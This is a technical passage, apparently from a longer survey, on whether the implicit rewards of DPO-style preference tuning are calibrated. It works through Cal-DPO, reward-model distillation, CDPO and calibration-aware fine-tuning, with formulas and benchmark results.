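For preferences, the first part grows when the answers change. Suppose a developer fits T = 2.05 on answers from older models, and a newer model's answers are closer in quality. If people agree with the implicit reward's 85%-confidence preferences only 60% of the time on the new answers, the corrected confidence of 70% is still ten points too high. The second part corresponds to a change of raters, because groups of people can differ in how often they prefer one answer in the same pair. Fixing both problems requires fresh labels from the people whose preferences matter, on answers from the current model.

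The same paper tries to correct confidence without such labels. Its method trains several reward predictors, gives more weight to those expected to be reliable for each case, and then shifts weight toward the lower predictions. Average ECE on four benchmarks of problems with images fell from 0.257 to 0.186, but an error of nearly 19 percentage points is still too large for a review cutoff.

### Cal-DPO

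Some methods try to get the reward right during training. Cal-DPO, by Xiao and colleagues, adds two squared errors to the preference loss:

−log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²,

where a is the log-ratio of the chosen answer and b that of the rejected one. The extra terms treat every chosen answer as having a true reward of ½ and every rejected one as having −½. These values are assumptions, the same for a 55% preference as for a unanimous one.

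The experiments used β = 0.001, so the targets for the log-ratios are +500 and −500. Many answers can't reach +500. Answer A in the 70-of-100 example has a log-probability of −120 under the reference model, and since no probability exceeds 1, its log-ratio can't exceed 120. In practice, the term may mainly push the probability of chosen answers strongly upward.

If the targets were reachable and there were many labels, 70% of them favouring A, the squared errors would dominate, and A's margin over B at β = 0.001 would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. DPO's formula converts this margin to a confidence of 0.60, whereas (1 + margin)/2 gives the correct 0.70. With a single memorised label, the margin would be 1 and DPO's formula would give 0.73, whatever the true rate.

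Cal-DPO improved the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback. The model scored 34.9% on grade-school mathematics with Cal-DPO, compared with 21.8% with DPO and 28.1% before training with either. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 21.7% with Cal-DPO and 10.5% with DPO. The implicit rewards of chosen answers also kept rising, as intended. None of the reported results measures whether preference confidence matches people's choices.

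### Copying an explicit reward model

Distillation offers a more direct route. Fisch and colleagues first train an explicit reward model r and then train the language model to minimise

[r(x, A) − r(x, B) − (r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B))]².

If the data cover all possible answers, the result is provably also the best tuned model for the explicit reward. The second step needs no human labels, so it can use any number of new pairs, including pairs with answers that the current model writes.

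Distillation also copies calibration errors. If the explicit model gives the 70-of-100 pair a confidence of 0.85, a perfect copy will too. A developer could therefore correct the explicit model with a temperature before distilling it. Mistral did something similar when training Ministral 3, using temperature-adjusted probabilities as labels.

The pessimistic version trains the language model to match whichever of several plausible reward models it already fits best, and adds a penalty of γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π) that pulls it back toward its reference. The aim is to improve on the reference even under the least favourable of the rewards. This can curb overconfidence, but the penalty also shrinks margins that were not too large.

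Fisch and colleagues also add the same penalty to plain DPO. In their simplified analysis of a single labelled pair, the margin stops growing when the confidence in the winner reaches 1 − γ/β. At γ = 0.1β this limit is 0.90, the same as label smoothing gives with ε = 0.1. Under both methods, the limit is the same for every memorised pair.

They tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling from five reward models with different length biases generally worked best. On a dialogue dataset with no added bias, the five-model version won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while the single-model version won and lost equally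 often. These results show more robust answers, but again they don't measure preference confidence.

### Better confidence in answers

Several other methods reduce calibration error after preference tuning, but the error they reduce is in the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that models state in words. They attached random confidence scores to the answers in RewardBench and found that reward models preferred the more confident version of an identical answer, whether good or bad. One of these reward models was the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model, Tulu 2.

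Leng and colleagues' method for DPO, called CDPO, adds two comparisons to the loss. One trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher reward when its stated confidence is high than when it is low, and the other does the reverse for the rejected answer. They report that CDPO lowers ECE relative to DPO without reducing accuracy. They also used these comparisons to correct an explicit reward model, which they then used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On a test of common-sense questions, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.121 and accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.1%.

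CDPO changes the implicit reward, but the added terms only compare two versions of the same answer, so they contain no information about how many people prefer one answer to a different one.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, worked with multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter. They suggest that preference tuning teaches models to concentrate on one option, and that this habit carries over to questions they can't answer. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the tuned model further on 3,000 questions with known answers. The table compares its ECE with that of temperature scaling, on similar questions and on a separate science test:

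| Model | Similar questions: original / temperature / fine-tuned | Science test: original / temperature / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than the simple temperature for every model on similar questions. On the science test, the temperature did better for Vicuna and about equally well for Llama. A stronger version of fine-tuning, which also trains on the text of the questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 0.090.

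These gains are consistent with *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which found that a Qwen3 model's answer confidence was less accurate after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Together, these results are good evidence that preference tuning can damage answer confidence and that a developer can repair it.

Answer calibration is weak evidence about implicit reward margins, because answer confidence and preference confidence are computed from different numbers. Suppose a tuned model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, and it is right on 80% of such questions, so its answer confidence is calibrated. If the reference model gave each option 0.5, the log-ratios differ by log 4, or 1.39, and at β = 0.1 the preference confidence is only 0.53. If the reference model already gave them 0.8 and 0.2, the preference confidence is 0.50, even if everyone prefers the correct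 answer.

The multiple-choice study's closest measurement to a margin is a ranking test on UltraFeedback. After fine-tuning, the Llama model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 74.6% of pairs, up from 73.0%. The test does not account for the reference model or the size of the gap between the two probabilities. Further fine-tuning changes every log-ratio without using any preference labels. A developer who relies on the implicit reward would therefore have to measure its calibration again.
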